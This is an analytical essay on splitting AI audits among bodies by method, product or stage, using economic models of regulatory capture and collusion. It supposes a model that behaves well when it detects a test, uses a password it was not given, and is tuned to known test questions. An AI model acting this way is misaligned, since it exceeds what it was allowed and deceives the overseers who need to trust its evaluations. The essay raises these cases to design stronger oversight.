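# Dividing AI auditing among separate bodies: effects on expertise, information sharing and regulatory capture

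## What is divided, and what capture means

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, against a standard or the company's own claims. Auditors have roughly three methods. They can give the system tasks and judge its output, study its internal workings, or read records of what it did in use. One organisation could do all three, or a government could give each job to a different body, in the hope that each gets better at its own work and that a company will find it harder to influence three overseers than one. The obvious worry is that nobody would then combine their findings.

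Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to release it next month. One body tests the model's behaviour and finds that it refuses dangerous requests. Another, with access to the model's internals, finds a pattern of activity that appears whenever someone tests the model. A third reads the logs of the company's own staff using the model and finds that it twice used a password nobody had given it. Each finding could be innocent on its own, but together they suggest that the model behaves well when it recognises a test and less well otherwise, which is a reason to delay the release. How auditing is divided affects who sees all three findings, and which body the company would have to influence if it wanted to prevent that.

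*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual classification of audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit a company checks its own product, in a second-party audit a customer or someone the customer hires checks it, and in a third-party audit an ostensibly independent organisation does. A third-party auditor may not be independent in practice, because a consultant whom the company picked and pays may also be called a third party. An assessor is an outside organisation that evaluates an AI developer or its models, and an embedded assessor is one whose people work inside the company.

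### The three methods

Behavioural testing means judging a model by its outputs on chosen tasks and scenarios. The auditor needs only black-box access, which is the ability to send the model inputs and see its outputs, though companies can grant more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI companies. Even at the lowest level, auditors can query several versions of the model and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous inputs and outputs. A few weeks of such testing should reveal the dangers that standard tests are good at finding, such as an ability to write working code for a cyberattack, but probably not abilities that take real skill to elicit.

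Testers cannot try every input, so they can find failures but cannot prove that none exist. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that a company that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Testers therefore need to keep their test questions secret and run the tests where the company cannot watch. They also need experts in the dangerous subjects being tested, such as biologists or security specialists, and enough computing power to repeat runs.

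*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, partly because the answers come from the system under audit and so match what it would do in practice. That is right about a single answer but less safe for a conclusion drawn from many answers, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites an open statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who fears that evaluators are losing the ability to observe models when the models believe nobody is watching.

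Interpretability access goes further, allowing an auditor to examine a model's weights and activations and use them to explain its behaviour. Weights are the numbers that make up a neural network, and activations are the numbers it computes on each run between input and output. Interpretability access is part of white-box access, which also lets an auditor train the model further and compute gradients (measures of how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly). An auditor can use gradients to search for an input that makes the model fail instead of guessing at one. With further training, or fine-tuning, an auditor can check whether an ability that the company thought it had removed comes back after a few examples.

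An example from Casper and colleagues shows what access to a model's internals adds. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics, and black-box testing yields many conversations with no pandering in them. An auditor with access to the activations can try to train a small classifier to tell, from the activations alone, whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do it, the model apparently lacks the information it would need to pander, which is stronger evidence than any number of conversations. However, a classifier may also fail because it is a poor one. Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect and describe the thorough analysis of large models as an open problem. An auditor also learns little from the weights about the rest of the product, including the filters around the model, the tools the company has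 connected to it, and the people who use it.

This work needs scarce specialists and hardware that can run the model. It also raises the hardest questions of secrecy, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The company can host auditors in a secure room on its own premises, or give them an interface that runs their programs on the model without releasing the weights. But a clever user of the interface could still reconstruct the weights from some quantities that look harmless. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure that lets the company object to particular requests and has someone else decide. If the company decided instead, it could also use its objections to steer the audit.

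Deployment logging means recording what a system does in real use, inside or outside the developing company, so that someone can review it later. Writers on AI auditing tend to treat it briefly. Casper and colleagues include deployment details in "outside-the-box access", along with source code, training data and the company's internal evaluations. In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, logs matter more at higher levels of assurance. The second level involves samples of training and testing logs, the third involves continuous monitoring of deployments, and the fourth involves tamper-evident logging across the company's whole infrastructure.

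Someone reading logs can find problems that no tester thought to look for, because the logs record real users doing real tasks. Logs can also reveal that the system in use differs from the one the auditors approved. But they can't show failures that haven't happened yet or acts that nobody recorded. A company that keeps its own logs can also choose which to hand over, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw random samples and to check the company's use of computing power for models it has not mentioned. This work takes the skills of a data engineer and an accident investigator, and it requires storage and automated monitoring. The confidential information involved is mostly that of users, whose conversations the logs contain.

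### Separation of duties, and other ways to divide

Separation of duties is an old rule of bookkeeping. One person authorises payments, another holds the money, and a third records receipts and payments. A clerk who did all three could pay himself and record the payment as rent. When the jobs are separated, he needs an accomplice, because the cash, the ledger and the approvals have to match.

The comparison between bookkeeping and AI auditing is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Three clerks' records of the same payment can be checked against each other, but auditors who divide a model by method record different things. A good test score does not contradict an odd pattern of activations, so somebody has to understand both well enough to see that they are related. The bookkeeping rule also separates the people who might steal, whereas dividing an audit separates the auditors and leaves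 the company undivided and aware of what it has told each of them.

Many firms already divide oversight internally. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes the standard model, in which managers who build products handle the risks these create, a second group of risk and compliance staff supports and challenges them, and an internal audit team checks both and reports to the board. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent said their organisation worked this way. Critics complain that putting several people in charge leaves nobody in charge, and that the second group may not realise it sees only what the first chooses to show. Schuett looked for good studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none, so its popularity is poor evidence that dividing oversight works.

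Instead of dividing auditing by method, a government could divide it by product, so that one body examines a company's chatbot and another its coding tool, each able to use every method. It could also divide auditing by stage of development, with one body responsible before release and another afterwards. Division by jurisdiction mostly happens without planning, when two countries each examine the same model for their own purposes.

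Each way of dividing audits leaves a different gap. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company. Under division by product, auditors are likely to miss a system that nobody listed, such as an internal research tool with wider permissions than any product on sale. Under division by stage, the company may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the first body finishes and before the second begins. Under division by method, auditors may find each component safe but miss the danger of combining them. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside a program that chains together many of its actions. Division by jurisdiction wastes the most effort, but it best allows bodies to check their findings against each other, because each has examined the whole company.

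As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues prefer a lead auditor who brings in specialists, coordinates them and takes responsibility for the conclusion. They also list compartmentalised audits, in which different auditors see different parts of the operation, as an existing way to protect a company's secrets. The two ideas are compatible only if the lead auditor can see every part, and that access makes the lead auditor the auditor most worth influencing.

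### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Scholars disagree about how much the term should cover. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue for a narrow definition, in which regulation is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry has brought this about on purpose. Under this definition, anyone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, demonstrate a shift away from it, and provide evidence that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the shift. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a much broader definition from Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does.

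Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss real cases, and think this is better than alleging capture whenever an industry benefits from its regulator. They treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture the public still benefits from the regulation, though less than it should, while under strong capture it would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime. For AI auditing, it seems sensible to keep the demand for evidence but count influence whether or not anyone planned it, since an assessor that has gradually come to think like the company is no use to the public in either case.

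Payment is the most obvious route to capture. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to another the next year. Brundage and colleagues point out that a fee that does not depend on the result does not solve this, because the auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on the result. Access is also worth money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has said that it takes no other payment from AI companies. According to NPR, it has also disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and computing power it does not fully pay for, give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

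Officials who hope to work in industry later also have a motive to stay on good terms with it. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) reports that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. In discussing how regulators and companies come to collude, *Both eyes open* (2023) notes that in AI the same few people tend to be qualified to work for either.

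An overseer can come to rely on the company's information without any bad motive. If it has to ask the company how a system works, it will hear the company's version and may lack the means to question it. *Law Proofing the Future* lists this imbalance of knowledge, rapid innovation and the concentration of resources in a few firms as reasons why AI is especially prone to capture.

The last route to capture is a shared outlook. Kwak argues that regulators tend to favour people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. He describes a bank executive who, in 2010, introduced himself to someone he thought was from the new consumer protection agency. The person, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that this influence decided the outcome, because those involved always have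 other, respectable reasons for their beliefs.

Capture is easy to confuse with honest error or lack of capacity. Until 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests of face recognition software, so for years it missed that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The omission was convenient for the vendors, but Raji and colleagues attribute it to limited audit capacity, and nothing in their account suggests that the vendors arranged it.

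Errors that favour the company do not prove that an overseer has been captured. An honest overseer short of time or skill also errs in the company's favour, because it overlooks faults far more often than it invents them. Companies partly decide how much time overseers have. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. If a company keeps the window short because it fears what a longer one would reveal, lack of capacity has become a means of capture. The auditors miss the same faults if the company is merely in a hurry.

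### One report or all of them

When auditing is divided among several bodies, they need a rule for what happens when they disagree. Under the one-report rule, a warning from any one body is enough to trigger action. The unanimity rule allows action only if every body agrees. Requiring every body to approve a release is an example of the one-report rule, though it can sound like unanimity, because any one body can stop the release.

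Suppose, for illustration, that three bodies each have a 60 per cent chance of noticing a real fault, independently of one another. The chance of an alarm is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent, under the one-report rule, and 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, under the unanimity rule. The one-report rule also produces more false alarms. If each body wrongly objects to one sound model in ten, again independently, the one-report rule holds up about 27 per cent of sound models and the unanimity rule 0.1 per cent.

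That calculation assumes the overseers' errors are independent. Overseers can miss the same fault for the same reason, which is called correlated error. For example, all three might have relied on the company's statement about which version it would release. If their errors coincide completely, three bodies catch 60 per cent of faults under either rule, the same as one body would.

Dividing auditing by method also means that the bodies look for different things. If a fault shows only in the activations, the body with interpretability access has its 60 per cent chance of finding it, and the others have none. The one-report rule then catches the fault 60 per cent of the time, while the unanimity rule never catches it.

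The same reasoning applies to capture. *Both eyes open* argues, without testing the idea, that even a powerful company would find it hard to collude with most of a large set of private regulators whose responsibilities overlap. The argument depends on that overlap, because without it a company that knows where its problem lies has to win over only the one body placed to see it, even under the one-report rule. Brundage and colleagues state that audits at their third level assume at least one auditor is honest and competent. That assumption is too weak for a team that divides the work by method, because the honest auditor must also be the one examining the area where the problem lies.

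### Where evidence can come from

AI auditing is too new for its own record to settle these questions, so most of the evidence comes from elsewhere. Economists have modeled overseers whom a company can bribe or mislead. These models show that an effect follows from stated assumptions, and often which assumption it depends on, but they don't measure how large the effect is among real officials. Carpenter and Moss complain that researchers studying capture have too often used elegant models in place of evidence.

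Experiments with human auditors can establish cause, because the researcher decides who works under which arrangement. But these experiments are short and have small stakes, so they cannot reproduce the friendships auditors form with the industry over a career. In experiments on AI models, researchers can plant a fault and see which methods find it. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, though, and usually no company is trying to hide it.

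Bank supervision and company audit provide decades of evidence from settings where real money was at stake and people were under real pressure. But banks were not assigned to supervisors at random, so a difference between two regimes may reflect differences between their banks. Inquiries into bank and intelligence failures can trace a single warning from person to person and find where it stopped. However, governments commission these inquiries after disasters and rarely ask why a divided system worked, so the inquiries cannot show how often division fails. The contracts, disclosures and laws that now govern AI assessors show who may look at what and who pays, but not what an assessor overlooked or agreed to leave out.

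## Economic models of capture with one overseer and with several

Economists usually model capture as a purchase, in which a company decides whether it is worth paying an overseer to keep quiet about something the overseer has found. These models leave out the friendships and shared assumptions that Kwak describes, but they make the claim that several overseers are harder to capture than one precise enough to check.

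### One supervisor

The standard model comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986). A principal owns a business, an agent does the work, and a supervisor sometimes learns how hard the work was. When the supervisor learns nothing, an agent who had an easy job can claim it was hard and keep the extra pay. So if the supervisor discovers that the job was easy, the agent will pay him to say he found nothing. Tirole argues that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the principal.

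A little algebra shows when honesty is worth more to the supervisor than silence. Let V be what silence is worth to the agent, which is also the most he would pay for it. Secret payments are wasteful, because the two parties have to disguise them and cannot go to court if one of them cheats. A payment of V is therefore worth only kV to the supervisor, where k is a fraction between 0 and 1. If the principal pays a reward w for a report, the supervisor reports when

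w ≥ kV.

With V at 100 and k at one half, a reward of 50 is enough to keep the supervisor honest. If the reward is only 30, the agent can offer 80, which is worth 40 to the supervisor, and both of them gain. If there is also a probability p that someone later discovers the supervisor's silence, and he then loses L, the condition becomes w + pL ≥ kV. The principal can therefore keep the supervisor honest by raising the reward, raising the risk of exposure, or tightening controls on secret payments. He can also reduce V by making the agent's pay depend less on results, which gives the agent less to hide but also less reason to work hard.

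If k is 1 and nobody ever discovers a secret deal, the principal has to give the supervisor the whole 100 saved on the agent, and might as well not employ him. *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (1999) discusses a version of the model, published by Tirole in 1992, in which everyone is indifferent to risk. It explains that the supervisor is still worth employing in that version if secret payments are costly and his evidence is "hard", meaning roughly that others can verify it and that he can hide it but not forge it.

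AI auditors have some evidence of this kind. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, anyone with access can run the test again. Activations that seem to show the model has detected the test are softer evidence, because experts can disagree in good faith about what they mean. An auditor with soft evidence can exaggerate faults as well as hide them, so a large reward for reporting faults would also encourage false alarms. The auditor could even threaten a company with an undeserved bad report.

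The agent may also pay the supervisor in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. This result offers little reassurance for AI auditing, where a thorough search is expensive and often finds nothing. An auditor who runs only the easy tests also leaves no suppressed finding to discover later.

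### Internal and external auditors

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study shareholders who rely on an auditor to check a manager. They find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. But the heaviest possible punishment is not the best one, even when audits are free and shareholders can punish the manager without limit. A manager facing a heavier punishment will offer a bigger bribe to avoid it, so keeping the auditor honest costs more. In the example above, doubling V to 200 also doubles the reward needed, from 50 to 100. A law that took a model off the market after one bad report would likewise encourage bigger bribes, so it would need stronger safeguards against bribery than a law that imposed a modest fine.

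Kofman and Lawarree also distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are costly but never collude. An external auditor can keep an internal one honest without checking every case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the external auditor rechecks one case in four and always finds what the internal auditor hid. Silence is then worth 75 to the manager instead of 100, and the internal auditor's half share falls from 50 to 37.5. If the internal auditor would lose 100 when exposed, he also expects to lose 25 by keeping quiet. A reward of 12.5 is then enough to keep him honest, instead of 50.

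This works because the model assumes that the external auditor is honest, which doesn't fit an assessor that depends on a company for fees or access. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) presents a later model in which the auditor may be honest or dishonest and the principal doesn't know which. To prevent all collusion, the principal has to reward honest auditors for refusing bribes they would have refused anyway. Tolerating some collusion can be cheaper, though the dishonest auditors then weaken the deterrent.

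### Regulators who don't know what the others found

Laffont and Martimort (1999) make the best-known case for splitting oversight in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*. They assume that every regulator is open to corruption, so the result does not depend on finding an honest one. They also split the means of monitoring as well as the tasks, so their model is the closest of these to dividing AI auditing by method. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) explain the mechanism in *The Public Management of Risk*. The separated regulators have different information, and "Chinese walls" stop each from seeing what the others have. A regulator who wants to sell his silence therefore does not know what it is worth to the firm, and strikes a worse bargain.

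Suppose, for example, that a firm has two secrets. It keeps 80 in excess profit if the government learns neither, 20 if the government learns one, and nothing if the government learns both. Assume also that k is 1, so the recipient gets the full value of a bribe.

A single regulator who looks for both of a firm's secrets always knows how much the firm would save by his silence, which is 60 if he has found one secret and 80 if he has found both. The government has to pay him as much to keep him honest.

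Now suppose regulator A looks for the first secret and regulator B for the second. A has found his. The firm knows whether B has found the other, but A doesn't. If B has found nothing, A's silence is worth 60 to the firm. If B has found the second secret and will report it, the firm will lose most of its excess profit anyway, and A's silence is worth only 20. A has to name a price without knowing which case he is in, and the firm will accept in both cases only if the price is 20 or less. If A wants to be certain that the firm will accept, a reward of 20 is enough to keep him honest, and the same is true of B. The government now pays 20 for one secret and 40 for both, instead of 60 and 80.

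The result depends heavily on A making only offers he is certain the firm will accept. Laffont and Martimort call such offers "safe", and say that their result holds if the firm's preferences or the order of moves change, as long as offers are safe. Suppose instead that A asks for 60. If the firm refuses, he files his report and collects his usual 20, so he loses nothing by trying. To stop him, the government would have to pay 60 whenever B has nothing to report, so it would no longer save anything on a single secret. Safe offers are a fair assumption where a firm that refuses a corrupt regulator is likely to denounce him, but a poor one where the request is only a hint that both sides can deny.

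Keeping the AI auditors from sharing information also conflicts with the aim of combining evidence. If they met every week to compare findings, each would know how much its silence was worth to the audited company, and this advantage of splitting them would disappear. As a possible compromise, each body could file its report with the government before seeing the others'. Someone could then combine the findings but could not easily suppress them, because each body would still have its own report. But the bodies could not use one another's discoveries to decide where to look next, which is a real loss when they have ten days to test a model.

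In banking, Boyer and Ponce (2012), in *Regulatory capture and banking supervision reform*, find that splitting powers between supervisors is better for social welfare than giving them all to one when capture is a concern. Reforms were instead concentrating powers. Boyer (2013), in *Supervision architecture and regulatory capture*, pointed out that Britain had just made the Bank of England responsible both for individual banks and for the stability of the whole system. VoxEU's *Should Europe reconsider its supervisory governance* recommends two agencies with different mandates in the same field, so that each can check the other. However, VoxEU describes Boyer and Ponce's model as an extension of Laffont and Martimort's. A flaw in the original would probably affect both, so the agreement between the two models is weaker support than it looks.

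Hiriart and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a firm decides whether to take costly precautions. One monitor may inspect the firm before any accident, and another may investigate afterwards. Both try to find out whether the firm was careful, and the firm can try to bribe either.

If one body does both jobs, its long relationship with the firm makes bribery easier. This assumes that secret payments become disproportionately harder to make as they get larger. For example, if hiding a payment of 40 costs 40 but hiding one of 20 costs only 10, a body that deals with the firm twice can take two payments of 20 and halve the cost of secrecy. If the jobs are separate, the first monitor also knows that somebody else may later uncover both the firm's carelessness and the corrupt deal. In the model, separation leads to more investigations after accidents, less capture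 and higher welfare.

Hiriart and colleagues give the example of Canada, where for many years the Department of Transport set aviation safety standards, operated airports, licensed airlines and also investigated accidents. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The US Department of Energy did the opposite at its nuclear sites, merging the office that developed safety policy with the one that oversaw safety, and Hiriart and colleagues doubt that this was wise.

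For AI, this is an argument for dividing auditing by stage. A body that reads deployment logs after release can discover that the body that tested the system beforehand ignored something. Division by method protects much less against this, because a body that studies activations may be unable to tell whether the body that reads logs left something out. Hiriart and colleagues make a related point about another model by Kofman and Lawarree, in which competing agencies are useful because their information is correlated. If two auditors examine the same thing and only one reports a fault, the other can be asked why it did not. The comparison is less useful when they examine different things.

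### The price of silence

The rule for acting on reports changes the price of capture, as another example with invented numbers shows. Hiding a fault is worth 100 to a company, and each body that has found the fault will keep quiet for 40. If one body does all the auditing, the company pays 40 and gains 60. If three bodies have all found the fault and the government follows a one-report rule, the company has to silence all three for 120, which is more than hiding the fault is worth. Under a unanimity rule, one missing report prevents action, so the price is 40 again.

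The price is also 40 when only one method can reveal the fault, even under the one-report rule, because the company can ignore the bodies that use other methods. This weakness is specific to dividing auditing by method. The body that can reveal the fault would stay honest only if its price were above 100, as with a single overseer.

This seems to contradict Laffont and Martimort, who also give the regulators different information and still find an advantage in separating them. But in their model, one regulator's discovery can change the value of the other's silence, and neither knows whether this has happened. When a fault shows up in only one place, the body that finds it knows that nobody else could have found anything that matters, so it can safely charge the full price for its silence.

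Three bodies with the same methods may still not be enough, because they won't always all find the fault. With the independent 60 per cent chances assumed earlier, at most two of them find it 78 per cent of the time, and the company can then silence them for 80 or less. But it has to know whom to pay. If it approaches a body that has found nothing, it reveals that there is a fault, and paying all three in advance costs 120. A company that sees each body's draft findings before the government does knows whom to pay, so the bodies would do better to file their findings with the government first and ask the company for corrections afterwards.

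If n bodies have found a fault and the government needs r reports before it acts, the company has to silence n − r + 1 of them to prevent action. For example, with three bodies and a requirement of two reports, the company pays 80 to silence two bodies and still makes a profit.

### Overseers who collude, and companies that set the terms

These prices apply when each overseer decides alone. Suppose the 40 consists of a lost reward of 20 and a 10 per cent chance of a penalty of 200, worth another 20. If the penalty is a risk mainly because one of the other bodies might talk, an agreement among all three to keep quiet removes it. Each then needs only 20, and the company can buy all three for 60. Several overseers protect against capture partly because each expects the others to be honest, so the same three bodies would be much cheaper to buy if each believed the others had already been bought.

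A company that sets the terms for all its assessors has further advantages. In Laffont and Martimort's main result, the regulators make the corrupt offers, and their ignorance costs them money. But an AI company usually knows more than its assessors and often writes the contract. In the example of the two secrets, A's ignorance no longer protects against a bribe, because a firm that knows B has found nothing can offer A 21, slightly more than his reward of 20, for a silence worth 60 to the firm.

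The company can also offer benefits other than money. In Tirole's condition k is below 1 because bribes lose value on the way to the supervisor. With access to an unreleased model, k may be above 1, since access costs the company little and an assessor's whole research programme can depend on it. If access that costs the company 20 is worth 40 to each body, k is 2, and the company can silence three bodies for 60. It may not need to ask for anything in return, since three assessors that shared METR's reason to stay on good terms with a company would all feel the same pressure.

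The company can also exploit rewards that depend on whether the government acts. Suppose the government follows a unanimity rule and pays each of three bodies 40 for its report only if it acts. The company promises each body 1 for its silence, or 41 if that silence alone prevents action. A body that expects another to stay silent knows that its own report would earn nothing, so it takes the 1. A body that expects both of the others to report takes the 41. All three therefore stay silent, and the company pays 3 in total. This scheme fails under a one-report rule, because any single report triggers action and earns the 40. It also fails if the government pays for sound reports whether or not it acts on them.

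Economic models are weakest at explaining capture that involves no exchange of money or favors. An overseer who shares the company's outlook may sincerely judge a worrying result harmless. Rewards for reporting problems will not change what he does, because he does not believe he has found one. Adding overseers helps only if some of them have a different outlook, and in a field this small, the auditing bodies may well all hire from the same few laboratories.

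Fiocco and Scarpa's *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets* comes closer than most papers to modelling this kind of influence. In its model, firms use expensive lunches and the promise of lucrative jobs to make a regulator care more about their profits. The regulator then gives the firms' interests more weight in every decision, rather than hiding particular findings. But because the firms have to pay for this influence, the model can't represent an official who already agreed with them.

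### When one regulator does better

Fiocco and Scarpa also find that a single regulator is sometimes better than two. They consider two monopolies whose products can replace each other, such as a railway and a motorway. If regulators know the firms' costs, the firms make no excess profit and have no reason to lobby. Two regulators then push prices below cost, because each ignores the extra subsidy that the other's firm needs as a result. Consumers gain from the low prices, but taxpayers lose more. A single regulator sets prices equal to cost and does better overall.

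Once the firms can keep their costs secret, they have profits to defend, so they lobby. If lobbying a shared regulator together costs them much less than lobbying it separately, splitting the regulator may be the better choice. *Transaction Costs, Institutional Design and the Separation of Powers* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) gives the same reason, using a model in which several interest groups coordinate their influence better when they all deal with one agency. This reasoning applies to AI if several developers lobby together, but it has little bearing on a single company facing three auditors, because that company has nobody to coordinate with.

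Fiocco and Scarpa also assume that administrative rules stop a single regulator from comparing the two firms' reports, though they accept that in principle it could compare them and punish inconsistencies. Both firms have the same costs in the model, so a regulator free to compare reports would notice if only one firm lied. The assumption matters a great deal for auditing because it leaves the main reason for having a single regulator, that it can put the evidence together, out of the comparison between one regulator and two.

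Other models differ on whether a second regulator is good for the firm. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that with two regulators the firm keeps less of the profit that comes from its private information, and that economic efficiency also falls. He argues that governments have several regulators because their ability to commit themselves is limited, so a government that could keep its promises would have less reason to divide regulation among several bodies. In Carrasco (2010), *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem*, the firm keeps more of its profit under two regulators, and so invests more and produces at lower cost. This result depends on the assumption that effort on one project makes effort on the other harder. Neither argument depends on corruption, so a government could have good reasons for or against several AI auditors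 even if capture were impossible.

Adding an overseer also adds someone to collude with. *Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure* shows that when employees collude easily, internal controls can reduce the combined payments that the owner and the employees expect, even while output improves. Several overseers can also each demand a bribe. As Hiriart and colleagues recount, Shleifer and Vishny found in 1993 that officials who set their demands independently produce excessive bribery. Hiriart and colleagues reply that Shleifer and Vishny took the amount at stake as fixed and did not consider how a government might redesign its institutions in response. That is a fair objection, but the government would first have to carry out the redesign. Under a one-report rule with soft evidence, each of three bodies could hold up a sound model until the company paid a bribe.

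A single body may also have practical advantages that have less to do with bribery. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a European Central Bank working paper, compares central with local bank supervisors. It argues that a central supervisor leaves banks less room to shop around for a lenient one, can use common rules and data, benefits from economies of scale and sees more of the banking system. The paper lists a possible lack of specialisation among the drawbacks. Shopping around would also be a danger in AI auditing if companies could choose which body examined them, but not if the law required every body to do its part of the audit.

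None of these models can measure how much more it costs to capture two real overseers than one. In *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans*, Fraccaroli describes the argument that shared bank supervision is safer because capturing two supervisors costs more. He notes that this argument rested on theory and anecdote before his study.

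## Models of specialisation, duplication and pooled evidence

Even honest overseers miss faults, and how a government divides their work affects how many they miss. Economists have studied this with models in which nobody takes bribes, but people have limited time, spend it where it benefits them, and know only part of what their colleagues know.

### Separating work by how easy it is to measure

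*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The model shows that the opponents could be right, because when part of a job is hard to measure, a bonus for the part that is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest, and a fixed salary can be better.

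AI auditing also combines work that is easy to measure with work that is hard to measure. The tests a team ran and the failures it found are easy to count. If a team studies a model's activations for six months and reports nothing alarming, it is much harder to tell whether the team was thorough, unlucky or idle. A single body that does both jobs and has to justify its budget each year will be tempted to run more tests. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, find a similar distortion in public agencies. If an overseer can see only some of an agency's effort and can only veto its proposals, the agency puts too much into the visible effort and too little into the rest.

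Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to split the job. In their model, an employer divides many small tasks between two identical workers. The employer does best by giving one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong performance pay, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker incentives and a lighter load. Because the workers are identical, the gain comes entirely from better incentives. For auditing, this would mean paying the testing body partly by results and giving the interpretability body a steady budget. If auditors also improve with practice at one method, specialisation has a further advantage that the model doesn't cover.

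The employer in the model also does best by making only one worker responsible for each task. Performance measures are noisy, so a bonus makes a worker's income uncertain, and the employer has to compensate him for that. The compensation is ½ra²σ², where a is the bonus rate, σ² is the variance of the measure and r is how much the worker dislikes risk. If two workers share a task, each needs the full bonus rate before he will work on it, so the employer pays for the risk twice and gets no extra work.

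The model provides a poor argument against duplicate audits because it counts two people's effort on a task as if one person had worked longer. It leaves out the benefit of a second auditor noticing something the first overlooked.

Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that an employer can't always separate the measurable part of a job from the rest, since the same worker often controls both quantity and quality. Dividing AI auditing by method has the same limitation, because the testing body can still run a thousand easy tests, which look better in an annual report, instead of spending a month trying to draw out one dangerous ability.

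### Giving opposite cases to different people

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different reason for dividing an inquiry, which *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises and extends. A decision-maker needs evidence for and against a change, but can't write an enforceable contract about the quality of evidence, so the investigators' pay has to depend on the decision. If a single investigator finds evidence for both sides, it cancels out, and the decision and his pay are the same as if he had found nothing.

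Suppose a government can tighten the conditions on a model's release, relax them or leave them alone. Searching for evidence for either change costs 6 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the government pays a single investigator only when the conditions change, one search gives him a 40 per cent chance of being paid. Searching on both sides gives him a 48 per cent chance, because the conditions change only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so he will do it only for a reward of at least 75. His expected pay is then 36, for work that costs him 12. If he can see the result of his first search before starting the second, he will stop if it succeeds, because evidence for the other side would lose him the reward.

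With two advocates, the government pays each only if the decision goes his way. An advocate who searches wins when he finds evidence and his opponent doesn't, which happens 24 per cent of the time, so a reward of 25 covers his cost. The government expects to pay 12 for both searches instead of 36.

This argument supports dividing an audit by conclusion but offers little support for dividing it by method. Testers, interpretability researchers and log readers can each find evidence for or against release, so each would face the single investigator's problem. An AI company already has a strong incentive to argue for release, so the closest application would be a body whose job is to make the case against it, using all three methods.

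The argument also depends on investigators being paid according to the decision reached. If the government can judge evidence well enough to pay for it directly, one body can investigate both sides. Beniers and colleagues also assume that investigators cannot forge or conceal evidence, which is a strong assumption to make about advocates. Palumbo, who uses this kind of model to compare legal systems, finds that using an unbiased investigator and limiting the decision-maker's discretion is sometimes better, depending on how likely a search is to find evidence.

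### Duplication and free riding

Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) is the classic defence of giving two agencies the same job, which reformers often regard as wasteful. Landau applied ideas from communication theory to government and argued that duplication protects it against the random failure of one agency. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, adds that agencies whose work only partly overlaps may each contribute something even when none of them fails.

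Agencies may work less hard when they know there is a backup. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that earlier writers took agencies' behaviour as fixed, and instead models agencies as choosing their own effort. Stephenson, drawing partly on Ting, explains the reduced effort as free riding. Each agency is tempted to leave expensive research to the others, more so as the number of agencies grows.

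An example with invented numbers shows how much a second auditing body can weaken the first's incentive to search. Suppose a model has a fault, and an auditing body values its discovery at 100, whoever finds it. A thorough search costs the body 48 and has a 60 per cent chance of finding the fault. A body working alone will search, because the expected benefit of 60 exceeds the cost. If a second body has the same job, each must decide whether to search without knowing what the other has done. If the second were certain to search, the first body's search would matter only when the second failed, so its expected benefit would fall to 24, half the cost.

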